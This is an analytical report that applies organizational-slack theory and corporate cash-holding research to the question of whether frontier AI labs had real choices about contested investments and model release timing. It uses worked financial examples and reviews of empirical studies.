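# Organizational slack as evidence of discretion in frontier AI lab decisions

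## What organizational slack is and how it could show that a lab had a choice

Organizational slack is a term from management research for the resources an organization holds beyond the minimum it needs for its current output, such as uncommitted cash or a machine that sits idle half the week. Researchers have mostly used the idea to explain how ordinary companies survive bad years and pay for experiments. It can also help outsiders judge whether frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, had a choice in their decisions. For example, a lab's leaders may say they had no alternative to taking money from a controversial investor or releasing a model sooner than critics thought safe. That claim is harder to believe if the lab had plenty of spare resources at the time.

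The three labs that matter here get their money in different ways. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and still raises its capital privately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission alongside its duties to shareholders. It states its mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Google DeepMind is the division of Google that develops the Gemini models (Fortune, 2025), so it spends its parent company's money.

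In July 2025 news broke that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told staff the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei conceded that this would "enrich dictators", but wrote that a rule against any bad person ever gaining from Anthropic's success is "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes it. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the dilemma "potentially unavoidable". That is a stronger claim than Amodei's, because a company can be free to follow a principle even when following it is difficult.

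Release dates raise the same issue. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, presented OpenAI's December 2025 release of GPT-5.2 as an answer to fears that the company was losing the AI race. Eight months later, OpenAI paused some of its work on a newer model, Astra, but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). So at least one lab can wait, by choice or necessity. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She thinks labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

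### Types of slack, and discretion

The definition above follows one by the management scholars Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati, who define slack as whatever exceeds "the minimum necessary to produce a given level of organizational output" (quoted in Malen, 2015, *Motivating and Enabling Firm Innovation Effort*). An older definition, from Richard Cyert and James March in 1963, is the gap between the resources an organization has and the payments it must make to hold its coalition of managers together (cited in Suzuki, 2013, *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*). The two definitions can classify the same pay differently at a lab whose senior researchers could soon leave for a rival. Pay beyond what the lab strictly needs for today's output is slack under the first definition, but it may not be under the second if it keeps those researchers from leaving.

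Unabsorbed slack is spare resources that an organization has not yet committed to any use. Suzuki gives cash and marketable securities as examples. An AI lab with two billion dollars in Treasury bills and no plan for them has unabsorbed slack that its leaders could redirect within days.

Absorbed slack consists of spare resources already built into operations, such as extra staff or excess machine capacity. In a lab, it might be a team of engineers on a side product, or partly idle compute (the computing capacity used to train models, run experiments and serve users). Malen points out that moving employees or equipment to new work takes training or reconfiguration, so absorbed slack is slow to free.

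Potential slack consists of resources that an organization does not hold but could raise. Bowman (2007) explains it as the capacity to borrow, so an organization that owes less has more of it. Suzuki excludes potential slack, arguing that companies do not realistically pay for innovation by taking on debt. That reasoning does not apply to frontier labs, which have paid for much of their growth with investors' money. Anthropic turned potential slack into cash when it closed its initial public offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Potential slack can also shrink quickly. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion but was struggling to close a $20 billion round.

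A company can lose money every month and still have slack. Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund (2011) note in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments* that a new firm's slack comes from its starting capital as well as its operations. An operating loss therefore does not show whether a young lab had a choice.

In this report, discretion means the range of actions that a lab's leaders could have taken without endangering the lab. This definition adapts the broader idea of managers' "latitude of action". Wangrow, Schepker and Barker (2015) review the literature on that idea in *Managerial Discretion*. In that literature, discretion comes from the industry, the organization and the individual manager. Slack is an organizational source. Cash reserves and unused borrowing capacity widen managers' options, while entrenched routines and powerful insiders narrow them.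 Wangrow and colleagues cite Google as a company with abundant resources whose bureaucracy probably still constrains its executives.

Slack is therefore different from discretion. Bradley and colleagues treat financial slack as perhaps the most discretionary resource a firm has, but they decline to treat it as a measure of discretion because other factors also affect discretion. Slack also doesn't push leaders toward any particular choice. Suzuki cites studies in which slack gives managers more room to act, whether they use that room to take risks or to avoid them.

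### From spare resources to a free choice

To conclude that a lab had a choice because it had money, one has to establish that the money was there when the leaders decided, that it was free to use, and that it could cover what the lab would lose by declining the deal or delaying the release. One also has to establish that the leaders knew all this and had the authority to act on it.

Whether a lab had slack when it made a decision is largely a question of timing. A December balance sheet is a poor guide to a September decision, and half of an announced ten-billion-dollar investment may not arrive until a year later. Money from the contested deal itself cannot count as slack, because a lab that looks rich the week after it took an investor's cash may have been poor the week before.

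A resource can also look spare when it is already committed to a particular use. Under Standard & Poor's *Methodology And Assumptions* (2014), the credit-rating agency's analysts set cash held for a specific bill due soon against that bill and leave it out of the company's liquidity. Idle compute calls for similar care, because chips that a lab reserves for peaks in user traffic will look unused when traffic is low.

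Whether a lab's slack could make up for what it loses by refusing depends on the kind of slack as well as the amount. If a lab turns down a partner who would have supplied scarce chips, and nobody else can deliver chips that year, a large bank balance does not replace them.

It is harder for outsiders to establish what leaders knew, because leaders decide based on forecasts and outsiders judge by results. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, well above forecasts, after its spending accelerated in the second half of the year. A fair judgment of a decision made in January 2026 would use the forecast from that month. US accounting rules have a workable standard for a related question, whether a company can stay in business. Managers must consider conditions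 that are "known and reasonably knowable" at the time, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern* (2020). By that standard, leaders who never checked their own cash position could not use ignorance of it as an excuse.

Leaders may also know the figures and still feel they have no choice. Wangrow and colleagues describe research in which chief executives who believe that events are outside their control are more likely to follow competitors, while those who believe they can control events innovate more and take greater risks. An executive who feels little control could sincerely feel forced into an early release even when the lab has plenty of money.

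Spare funds don't show that a lab's leaders had a choice if a board, an investor with a veto, or a parent company controls the money. Google DeepMind's leaders, for example, presumably cannot spend Google's cash as they please. But if they could not draw on that money, Google's leaders still could, so a claim that the lab's decision was necessary has to hold for Google's leaders.

### The affordability test

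Cash burn and runway help show whether a lab could afford to refuse. Cash burn is how much more cash a lab spends than it receives in a period. Runway is how long its cash will last at a given burn rate, so a lab with 12 billion dollars that burns 6 billion a year has a runway of two years. Neither figure separates spending the lab could stop from spending it could not, and neither includes the cost of refusal.

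A better test starts from usable slack, calculated over a stated period:

**usable slack = liquid funds + assured receipts − committed payments − minimum reserve**

Refusal was affordable if usable slack exceeded the cost of refusal.

The test borrows from credit analysis. Standard & Poor's subtracts a company's uses of cash from its sources, generally over the coming twelve months. An undrawn credit line counts as a source only if the bank has committed to it by contract, and the sale of a subsidiary counts once the company has a contract with a creditworthy buyer. For the basic question of whether liquidity is adequate, the analysts deduct maintenance spending, along with expansion projects that the company has contracted for or would probably continue in a downturn, but not expansion it could drop.

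Suppose a contested fund offers a lab $4 billion for shares. The lab plans to spend the money on training its next model but hasn't signed a contract for the run. If it refuses the offer and still wants the run, it must find the $4 billion itself, and that is its cost of refusal. It also owes $13 billion over the next twelve months. Of that, $8 billion is a non-cancellable commitment, a compute contract it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The other $5 billion covers payroll, debts and other bills.

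| Next twelve months, in billions of dollars | Commitments ignored | Commitments counted |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid funds | 12 | 12 |
| Assured receipts | 6 | 6 |
| Committed payments | 0 | −13 |
| Minimum reserve | −3 | −3 |
| **Usable slack** | **15** | **2** |
| Cost of refusal | 4 | 4 |
| **Could the lab afford to refuse?** | **Yes, with 11 to spare** | **No, it is 2 short** |

On the same day, an observer who knows only the lab's cash and sales would find its claim that it had no choice absurd, but one who has seen its contracts would take the claim seriously. Even with the contractual commitments counted, the lab's runway is about twenty months (12 billion divided by a burn of 7 billion a year), which sounds comfortable.

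The "no" is fragile as well, because it depends on two assumptions. The first is the size of the reserve, which is a judgment. With half a billion in reserve instead of 3 billion, usable slack would be 4.5 billion and the lab could afford to refuse. The second is that the training run must go ahead. If the lab shelved the run, refusal might cost it only 1 billion, say in bonuses to keep disappointed researchers, and the 2 billion in usable slack would cover that. The table therefore shows that the lab could not refuse and keep its plans, but in this case it could refuse and survive.

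American prosecutors face a version of this problem when a company says it cannot pay a fine. Benczkowski (2019), in *Evaluating a Business Organization's Inability to Pay a Criminal Fine*, instructs Justice Department attorneys that the company bears the burden of proof, and that harm to growth, future opportunities or planned product lines is generally not relevant. Attorneys should reduce the fine only as far as necessary to keep the company viable or to protect payments to victims. By that standard, having to shelve a training run would not show that a lab had no choice. The department was less strict in 2014, when, according to the trade publication CFO, it weighed whether the aluminium producer Alcoa could still fund its capital spending and worried that too large a fine would weaken the company as a competitor. The leaders of a frontier lab would surely prefer the Alcoa approach, and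 would argue that a lab that stops improving its models will soon have no business left to protect. That may be true of some labs at some times, but the claim needs separate evidence about how fast customers leave.

Benczkowski also tells attorneys to ask how the company came to be short of money, for instance whether its owners took capital out or it had recently paid for an expansion. The same question is useful for AI labs. If the invented lab signed its 8-billion-dollar compute contract in the spring and pleads necessity in the autumn, its leaders' own earlier decision left them with little choice.

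The formula leaves out potential slack. Standard & Poor's does not assume that a company can borrow in the debt markets, and accounting rules disregard, in the initial assessment, any plan to raise capital that the company has not fully carried out. Benczkowski, by contrast, wants attorneys to consider whether the company could borrow or sell shares. A creditor wants to be sure that the company will have the money, while a prosecutor wants to be sure that the company could not get it. Someone testing a lab's claim that it had no choice is in a position more like the prosecutor's, but without the power to demand cash-flow projections. Passing the affordability test is therefore strong evidence that the lab had the means to refuse, because it needed no new investor to do so. Failing the test is weaker evidence that the lab lacked the means, because a less contested investor may have been available.

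### How far slack should change one's mind

Suppose an outsider finds that a lab had slack when it made a contested decision. How much should that count? Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, set out the relevant rule for researchers who want to explain a single event. Let F be the hypothesis that the choice was free, C the hypothesis that it was forced, and S the observation of slack. Then

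P(F | S) / P(C | S) = [P(F) / P(C)] × [P(S | F) / P(S | C)]

The odds that the choice was free, given the slack, equal the odds before considering the slack multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of such slack if the choice was free, divided by its probability if the choice was forced. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the slack should not change the odds, even if it amounts to billions.

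Usable slack is stronger evidence of a free choice than a large cash balance, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a choice is initially as likely to have been free as forced. Labs often raise money just before large bills fall due, so a headline about a large cash balance might appear in 90 percent of free choices and 75 percent of forced ones. The headline is then 1.2 times as likely if the choice was free, which raises the probability that it was free from 50 to about 55 percent. Usable slack after all commitments might appear in 80 percent of free choices and 20 percent of forced ones. It is then 4 times as likely if the choice was free, which raises the probability from 50 to 80 percent.

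Finding no cash balance would be stronger evidence than finding one. On the same figures, a lab has no such balance in 10 percent of free choices and 25 percent of forced ones, so its absence lowers the probability of a free choice to about 29 percent. In political science, Bennett (2014), writing in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, distinguishes tests that a hypothesis must pass to remain viable from "smoking gun" tests, which are enough to sustain it. Checking for a cash balance resembles the first kind. Fairfield and Charman would drop these categories because evidence always confirms by degrees, and the percentages above show the asymmetry without them.

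Their more useful advice is to compare a hypothesis with specific rivals rather than with its bare negation. In their example, a murder suspect's glove is found at the scene of the crime. The glove is weak evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, but much stronger evidence if the only alternative is a stranger. "The lab was forced" similarly covers several explanations. The lab might have been short of cash, short of chips, afraid of losing its best researchers, or under orders from a parent company. Ample cash is unlikely under the first explanation but unsurprising under the other three. An analyst who has ruled out a shortage of cash therefore still has to examine the others separately.

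### Could have refused, should have refused

Slack bears on whether a lab could have refused a deal or delayed a release, but not on whether it should have. Benczkowski's memo separates these two questions by requiring the company and the prosecutors to agree on the penalty that the law and the facts call for before the company may argue that it cannot pay.

Whether a lab had slack is a separate question from whether its decision was right. Someone might conclude that Anthropic could have managed without Gulf money in 2025 but was right to seek it, because the capital would do more good in Anthropic's hands than the investors' profits would do harm. Someone might also find that a lab had no slack and still hold that it should have withheld a dangerous model, even if the business failed as a result.

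## What theory says spare resources do to an organization's choices

Scholars disagree about how spare resources affect the decisions of the people who control them. Some see slack as a cushion against pressure, while others see it as a temptation for executives to pursue their own aims. A third view is that a company may hold a lot of cash simply because it fears trouble. The disagreement matters for the likelihood ratio described above, because each theory gives reasons to expect slack more or less often when a choice is forced. Each also has implications for how a lab with plenty of slack will respond when asked to refuse a deal or delay a release, but none implies that it will simply agree.

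### A cushion that also pays for experiments

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March describe a company as a coalition of people who want different things. At an AI lab, safety researchers may want longer testing while the sales team wants a new model to sell. Each group goes along with the company's overall goals as long as it gets enough of what it wants.

In conventional economic theory, a company in equilibrium has no slack. Cyert and March thought that real companies settle for results they consider good enough, so surpluses build up. Suzuki explains in the 2013 review that the surplus steadies a company. In good years it absorbs resources that would otherwise raise everyone's expectations, and in bad years the company can cut the excess and still reach its targets. Suppose a lab has promised investors that it will lose no more than $5 billion this year, is on course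 to lose $4 billion, and lets its research teams spend the remaining billion on extra computing. If delaying a model by a month then costs $800 million in sales, the lab can cut back the extra computing and still keep its promise.

Slack also eases conflict. Suzuki (2015) writes in *Organizational slack, search antecedents, and R&D* that when slack runs short, managers go back to bargaining over who gets what, and they target activities whose contribution to the company's main goals is hard to calculate. Cyert and March's example was research. The contribution of safety testing is probably also hard to calculate, because the accidents it prevents do not show up in revenue. A lab with slack can satisfy both its testers and its sales team. It can also turn down an investor some employees object to and still pay for the projects other employees care about.

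So far the theory favors restraint, but Cyert and March also argued that slack funds projects that a tight budget would rule out, provided some group inside the company strongly supports them. Later scholars call this slack search, in contrast to problemistic search, in which a company looks for a solution because its results have fallen short. The theory therefore predicts faster development as readily as caution. A lab with slack might fund a long study of whether its models deceive users, or it might start a huge training run that its researchers have wanted for years.

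Suzuki makes the prediction more specific in two reviews. In the earlier one, Suzuki argues that slack weakens a company's efforts to refine what it already sells and strengthens its search for new knowledge. In the later one, Suzuki adds that slack makes a company less responsive to its rivals' research because managers turn their attention inward. If both arguments hold for AI, a lab with more slack will respond less quickly to a competitor's launch but take on more ambitious research. A postponed product would then be poor evidence that the lab had slowed down overall. Suzuki does not test these hypotheses.

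Suzuki notes that the coalition theory treats decisions as internal bargains and neglects outsiders, particularly shareholders. This gap matters for AI labs. A company's leaders also don't control all of its slack. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes slack as partly hidden reserves that help people escape management's constraints. A research team that quietly keeps spare chips has slack, but the chief executive may be unable to use those chips to make up for a refused deal.

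### Options that leaders notice and others accept

Hambrick and Finkelstein (1987) gave outsiders a larger role. They wanted to reconcile the view that executives shape their companies with the view that the environment largely determines which companies survive. They argued that executives matter more where they have more discretion, and that money is only one source of discretion.

In their account, a chief executive has discretion when aware of several courses of action that lie within "the zone of acceptance of powerful parties". Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst (2013), in *(How) Does discretion change over time?*, express this as the overlap between two sets:

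**discretion = options the leader is aware of ∩ options that powerful parties will accept**

Suppose a controversial investor offers a lab funding. The lab could take the offer, find another investor, shrink its next training run or borrow. The chief executive has thought of all of these except borrowing, and the board and the largest shareholders would reject only the smaller training run. That leaves two options, taking the offer or finding another investor. An extra $5 billion in the bank could add a third, paying for the run from reserves, but only if the chief executive thinks of it and the board will tolerate smaller reserves.

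Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst criticize earlier studies for measuring discretion from the circumstances of an industry or organization. These studies measure the most discretion an executive could have in those circumstances, because they assume the executive knows every acceptable option. An outsider who uses a lab's accounts to estimate its discretion makes the same assumption, and usually also has to guess what the board would accept.

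On this theory, a leader who never thinks of refusing has no discretion to refuse. That is a sensible way to predict behavior but a poor way to judge a leader's claim to have had no choice, since it would excuse leaders for not looking for alternatives. The excuse is weaker because, as Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst themselves argue, managers can attend to only a few issues at once but have some control over which ones, so they can widen or narrow their own discretion. In the case of Anthropic and the Gulf states, Amodei knew that refusal was an option, since he weighed a principle in his message to staff that would have ruled the investment out.

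The theory also suggests that some choices are freer than others at the same level of slack. Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst note that complex and uncertain options may escape constraint because powerful parties cannot easily block what they cannot observe. Investors would struggle to notice two more weeks of testing before an unannounced release, but would notice if the lab turned down several billion dollars. A lab may therefore have more freedom to make short, quiet delays than to refuse large deals.

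### Free cash and managers' own aims

Slack is viewed more critically in agency theory, which studies conflicts between a company's owners and the managers who run it for them. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defines free cash flow as cash flow beyond what a company needs to fund every project with a positive net present value. A project has a positive net present value if its future receipts, discounted at the return investors require, are worth more than it costs. For example, a training run that costs $100 million and brings in $115 million a year later qualifies if investors require a 10 percent return, because the receipts are worth about $104.5 million today. It doesn't qualify if they require 20 percent, because the receipts are then worth only about $95.8 million.

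Jensen argues that managers should pay free cash to shareholders but have reasons to keep it. Growth gives them more resources to control, tends to raise their pay and creates posts they can promote people into. Keeping the cash also lets them avoid asking investors for money and facing their scrutiny. Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which made the companies rich just when their industry needed to shrink. They went on exploring, although estimates of the value of their finds ranged from under 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon an office-equipment maker.

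If Jensen is right, slack frees a lab's leaders from their investors, and their choices then depend on what they want. Those who care most about safety could pay for longer testing. Those who want growth would accept a contested investment even if the lab had plenty of money, because it gives them more to control. Those who want prestige might release a model early to beat a rival. All of these choices would be free, so a rich lab's acceptance of a deal is not evidence that it needed the money. But the theory can explain any decision after the fact if the analyst infers the leaders' aims from the decision itself. Evidence about their aims has to come from elsewhere, such as what they gave up for safety or growth in the past.

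Jensen's argument fits some frontier labs better than others. He thought that free cash was most dangerous in companies with large cash flows and poor growth prospects. Fast-growing companies with profitable projects and no free cash flow have to return regularly to the financial markets, where investors can judge their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic look more like these companies than like the oil giants, while Google's established businesses generate the kind of cash Jensen had in mind. But once a funding round closes, a lab's leaders may be able to spend for many months without asking anyone. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999), in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings*, make the same point about cash reserves in general, which let managers pay for investments that the capital markets would refuse to finance.

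The definition of free cash is also hard to apply because it depends on forecasts. If a lab's leaders expect their next few models to be worth trillions of dollars, they will calculate that nearly every training run has a positive net present value and conclude that the lab has no free cash, however much it holds. An investor with a more modest forecast would regard much of the same money as free.

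Jensen's remedy was debt. If a company borrows and hands the proceeds to its shareholders, its managers must meet the payments or risk bankruptcy court, so they can no longer spend future cash freely. A long compute contract also commits future cash, but to growth, so leaders who want growth may welcome it.

The evidence on whether managers waste spare cash is mixed. Opler and colleagues found that companies holding more cash than their circumstances would predict spent only slightly more than others on new projects and acquisitions. Later studies cited in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash Than They Used To?* (Bates, Kahle and Stulz, 2006) suggest that managers whom shareholders find hard to remove do spend excess cash quickly. An analyst applying Jensen's theory to a lab should therefore ask who could dismiss its leaders.

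### Cash held against danger

A company may also hold cash because it expects to need it, which John Maynard Keynes called the precautionary motive. Opler and colleagues consider a company short of liquid assets if it has to cut investment or dividends, or raise money by selling securities or assets. Each extra dollar in reserve makes a shortage less likely but earns a low return. The company should keep adding cash until the cost of holding one more dollar equals the expected shortage costs that the dollar would avoid.

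Suppose that holding another $1 billion costs a lab $30 million a year in lost returns. A lab with steady subscription income avoids $30 million a year in expected shortage costs by holding a fifth billion, so it stops at $5 billion. A lab whose revenue could halve within months avoids $200 million a year by holding a fifth billion, so it keeps adding cash until it has $20 billion. The second lab has four times as much cash as the first, but neither holds more than it needs.

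Opler and colleagues tested this account on publicly traded American companies from 1971 to 1994. Companies with strong growth opportunities and riskier cash flows held more cash relative to their other assets, while large companies and those with high credit ratings held less. In theory, research-heavy companies also have a particular reason to hold cash, because outsiders find research hard to value and these companies may be unable to sell shares at a fair price when they most need to. It therefore makes sense for them to raise money before they need it, while investors are well informed. A large funding round may show only that a lab's leaders chose a good time to raise money.

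Bates and colleagues found that average cash holdings at American industrial companies rose from 10.48 percent of total assets in 1980 to 24.03 percent in 2004. Riskier cash flows were an important reason, along with smaller inventories and more spending on research. The average ratio almost tripled among companies losing money and rose much less among profitable ones. When Bates and colleagues fitted the earlier model to data from the 1980s, it accounted for average holdings from 2001 to 2004 with no abnormal excess, so the rise in cash did not clearly reflect an increase in slack.

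A large balance can therefore be a sign of danger. If endangered labs hold large balances more often than secure ones do, the likelihood ratio for a large balance alone falls below 1, and an outsider who finds one should be slightly more willing to believe that a choice was forced. The formula for usable slack partly corrects for this by subtracting a minimum reserve, but the reserve has to grow with the uncertainty. The invented lab in the earlier table had $2 billion of usable slack after a $3 billion reserve. If volatile revenue justified a $6 billion reserve instead, the lab would be $1 billion short before it refused anything. Opler and colleagues could estimate normal holdings from 87,117 annual observations of companies. There are too few frontier labs to do the same, so the right reserve for a lab is a matter of judgment.

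Cash held as a precaution can still let a lab refuse a deal. Companies keep reserves to get through bad years, and Opler and colleagues found that those that used up their excess cash did so mostly by covering operating losses. A lab could draw on its reserve in the same way after refusing a deal, but it would then have less protection against the next shock and might not be able to refuse a second deal.

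### Rivals who exploit a shortage

Competitors can make a shortage of cash more dangerous. Investors can try to keep managers honest and diligent by committing to end a company's funding if it performs badly. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, argue that this commitment gives rivals a reason to make the company perform badly, in the hope of driving it out of the market.

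In simplified form, an attack pays for a rival when

**p × w × G > c**

A rival's attack pays when p × w × G is greater than c. Here p is how much the attack raises the chance of poor results, w is how much poor results raise the chance that investors withdraw and the company closes, G is what the rival gains from the closure, and c is the cost of the attack. Suppose a rival could spend $1 billion on price cuts that raise a lab's chance of a bad year by 30 percentage points. If a bad year makes closure 50 points more likely and closure is worth $10 billion to the rival, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10, or $1.5 billion, so the attack pays. If the lab's investors were more patient and a bad year raised the chance of closure by only 20 points, the expected gain would be $0.6 billion and the attack would not pay. But managers who are sure of their funding have less reason to perform well,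 so Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract balances that risk against the risk of attack.

The rival succeeds by damaging the company's relationship with its creditors, and it doesn't need to deceive anyone about the company's prospects. In *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, a working-paper version of the theory, everyone knows that the company's production is worth funding. *Product Market Threats and the Value of Corporate Cash Holdings* lists exceptionally low prices and saturation advertising among the tactics a rival might use. An AI company might cut the price of access to its models or time a launch to overshadow a competitor's, although ordinary competition would look much the same from outside.

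This theory makes some claims that a lab had no choice more credible. A lab with little cash that declines an investment risks letting rivals take advantage. The risk is greatest if its existing investors pay in installments that depend on results. A delayed release could itself be the poor result that leads them to stop paying. Cash protects against this risk. In *The Influence of Product Market Dynamics on the Firm's Cash Holdings*, Haushalter, Klasa and Maxwell (2007) found that companies hold more cash when their growth opportunities overlap more with those of rivals. Frontier labs compete for many of the same customers, so part of what looks like slack in their accounts may be a defense against rivals.

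Spare cash can also help a company compete more aggressively. Fresard (2010), in *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, used changes in import tariffs to identify sudden increases in competition. Companies with large cash reserves later gained market share at their rivals' expense, especially when the rivals had trouble raising money. A rich lab that agrees to wait may therefore give up a chance to pull ahead of weaker competitors, and it might refuse for that reason even though it could easily afford to wait.

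### Telling the theories apart

More than one of these theories can be true of the same lab. If a lab holds $20 billion, $15 billion might be protection against a bad year and the other $5 billion free for whatever its leaders want. The balance on a single date doesn't reveal this split, so the most useful observations involve a change in the lab's circumstances or a comparison with another lab.

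| Theory | Prediction for a lab with ample slack | Observation that would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Cyert and March: slack as a cushion | It can refuse or delay without a fight between its teams, but may also start riskier projects | When money runs short, the lab first cuts work whose value is hard to measure, such as safety research |
| Hambrick and Finkelstein: discretion | It refuses or delays only if its leaders consider doing so and powerful parties accept it | Labs with similar slack but different boards or investors choose differently |
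| Jensen: free cash | It follows its leaders' own aims, so it may accept a deal it does not need | New money goes to aims the leaders already had, especially where nobody can easily remove them |
| Opler and colleagues, Bates and colleagues: precaution | It may have less room than its balance suggests, and guards its reserve | Cash rises as income becomes less predictable and falls when the risk eases |
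| Bolton and Scharfstein: predation | It can refuse or delay with less fear of attack than a cash-poor lab | Rivals cut prices when a lab's funding is in doubt and stop once it is secure |

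## Studies that measure slack in ordinary companies

Company accounts have no line for slack, so researchers testing the theories above have to infer it from published figures or ask managers about it. Together they have studied several hundred thousand companies, few of them much like a frontier lab, and their results depend heavily on how they measured slack.

### Ratios from published accounts

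In 1981 the management scholar L. J. Bourgeois pointed out that writers credited slack with reducing conflict, encouraging office politics and much else, usually without trying to measure it. Bourgeois proposed tracking a company's financial ratios from year to year, using only published data. A company has probably gained slack if it keeps more of its profit than it did the year before, holds more working capital for each dollar of sales and owes less relative to its equity. This method shows whether slack has risen or fallen, but not how many dollars the company could spare.

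Many later studies use a separate ratio for each type of slack. Naibaho and Hardiata's *The Influence of Organizational Slack on Firm Performance Moderated by Managerial Ability* applies the three usual ratios to 678 companies in Southeast Asia. It uses the current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) for unabsorbed slack, overhead divided by sales for absorbed slack, and debt divided by equity for potential slack, where a lower ratio means more slack.

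All three could mislead at an AI lab. The current ratio counts only debts already incurred. It generally leaves out payments for computing capacity that a supplier has yet to deliver, even if the lab can't cancel the contract. The invented lab in the affordability test had $12 billion in liquid funds and $13 billion to pay over the next twelve months. If only $3 billion of that was for debts already on its books, its current ratio would be 4, which looks very safe. Yet the lab could not turn down $4 billion without changing its plans. The ratio can also understate slack. When customers pay for a year's access in advance, the lab records a liability, although providing the service may cost much less than they paid.

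The overhead ratio mostly misses a lab's absorbed slack, because the spare capacity is likely to be in research staff and chips, whose costs companies report under research or cost of sales. The ratio also falls when sales grow quickly. If a lab's overhead doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion while its sales quadruple from $5 billion to $20 billion, the ratio drops from 20 to 10 percent, even though the lab now has more staff it could reassign.

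The debt ratio depends on book equity, which shrinks as a company loses money. A lab that has raised $30 billion from shareholders and lost $25 billion has $5 billion of equity on its books. If it also has $5 billion of debt, its ratio is 1, which suggests limited room to borrow even if investors would buy another $20 billion of its shares. A low ratio may mean that the lab has room to borrow or that lenders turned it down.

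*A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack* (Lewis, 2013), a dissertation on American biotechnology firms, reviews literature showing that research-heavy companies find it harder to borrow. One reason is that the assets behind research projects make poor collateral. Lewis's main criticism of slack studies is that many of them treat low debt as slack, or count all of a company's cash, including money set aside for foreseeable expenses. Comparing a company's cash with the average for similar companies doesn't solve the problem, because companies' needs differ.

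Lewis suggests dividing financial slack by spending on research and development. This makes sense for AI labs, since $10 billion of uncommitted cash would pay for ten years of research at a lab that spends $1 billion a year, but only six months at one that spends $20 billion. The drawback is that a lab's leaders choose its research budget. If a lab plans to double its research spending, its ratio halves, but until it signs contracts it still has the same cash to make up for a refused deal.

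Researchers can also ask managers directly. Lewis recommends asking how much disruption a given cut to the operating budget would cause, because managers tend to underestimate costs and overestimate revenue when they estimate a surplus themselves. That may work in an anonymous survey, but a lab's leaders who have just told the public they had no choice would have a reason to exaggerate the disruption.

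### Levels or changes

Researchers can reach different findings depending on whether they measure the level of slack or changes in it. *An examination of the relationship between financial slack and organizational strategy*, a dissertation on companies in two industries, compares Bourgeois's relative measures with absolute measures that other researchers proposed in 1983. The companies' strategies varied consistently with the absolute measures, but their link with the relative measures was not statistically significant.

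Absolute and relative measures of slack can conflict. If one lab's uncommitted cash falls from $20 billion to $12 billion in a year while another's rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, then by a relative measure the first has lost slack and the second has gained it. But only the first could give up a $4 billion investment. The level of slack is therefore the better guide to whether a lab could afford to refuse. Changes still help in judging whether pressure was building, since a sharp fall just before a decision makes a claim of necessity more believable.

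The dissertation also tested Litschert and Bonham's earlier argument that managers with plenty of slack can follow their own values, while managers with little must adopt the strategy their circumstances call for. If that were right, high-slack companies in similar circumstances would differ more from one another than low-slack companies do, but the dissertation found that this was not necessarily so. Low-slack companies in different circumstances also tended to choose the same strategy, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. If three well-funded labs all release models early, their similarity is therefore weak evidence that any of them had to do so.

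These measurement problems are common across the field. *Reeling in the slack* (Mount, Ertug and colleagues, 2024), a review of 229 studies, found that researchers often categorize and treat seemingly identical kinds of slack differently. Two studies of "slack" can therefore reach different results because one measured cash and the other measured staff.

### Slack and innovation

The best-known study of slack and innovation, Nohria and Gulati's *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996), surveyed 264 departments of two multinational corporations instead of using company accounts. Departments with moderate slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal. Nohria and Gulati argue that this is because slack encourages experiments but weakens discipline over them. Their follow-up article on the same departments, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997),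 adds that departments with too little slack avoid any experiment whose success is uncertain, while those with too much become complacent.

Researchers usually look for such a curve by fitting an equation of this kind:

**innovation = a + b × slack + c × slack²**

If the coefficient on slack (b) is positive and the coefficient on slack squared (c) is negative, innovation rises with slack until slack reaches −b/(2c), then falls. For example, if b is 4, c is −0.5 and slack is measured on a scale from 1 to 7, slack adds 3.5 points to innovation at 1, 8 points at the peak of 4, and 3.5 points at 7.

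This method is weak because the fitted curve has to turn down somewhere. Even if innovation levels off at high slack without falling, a few unusual cases can put the curve's peak within the range of the data. Lewis reports that the evidence for a fall depends on a small number of such outliers. It is therefore still uncertain whether a great deal of slack harms innovation or merely stops helping it.

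Even if the curve is right, an outsider cannot judge a lab's freedom just from seeing that it has produced few new ideas, because departments at both ends of the curve innovate little. Those with the least slack lack the resources to experiment, while those with the most have the resources but lack discipline.

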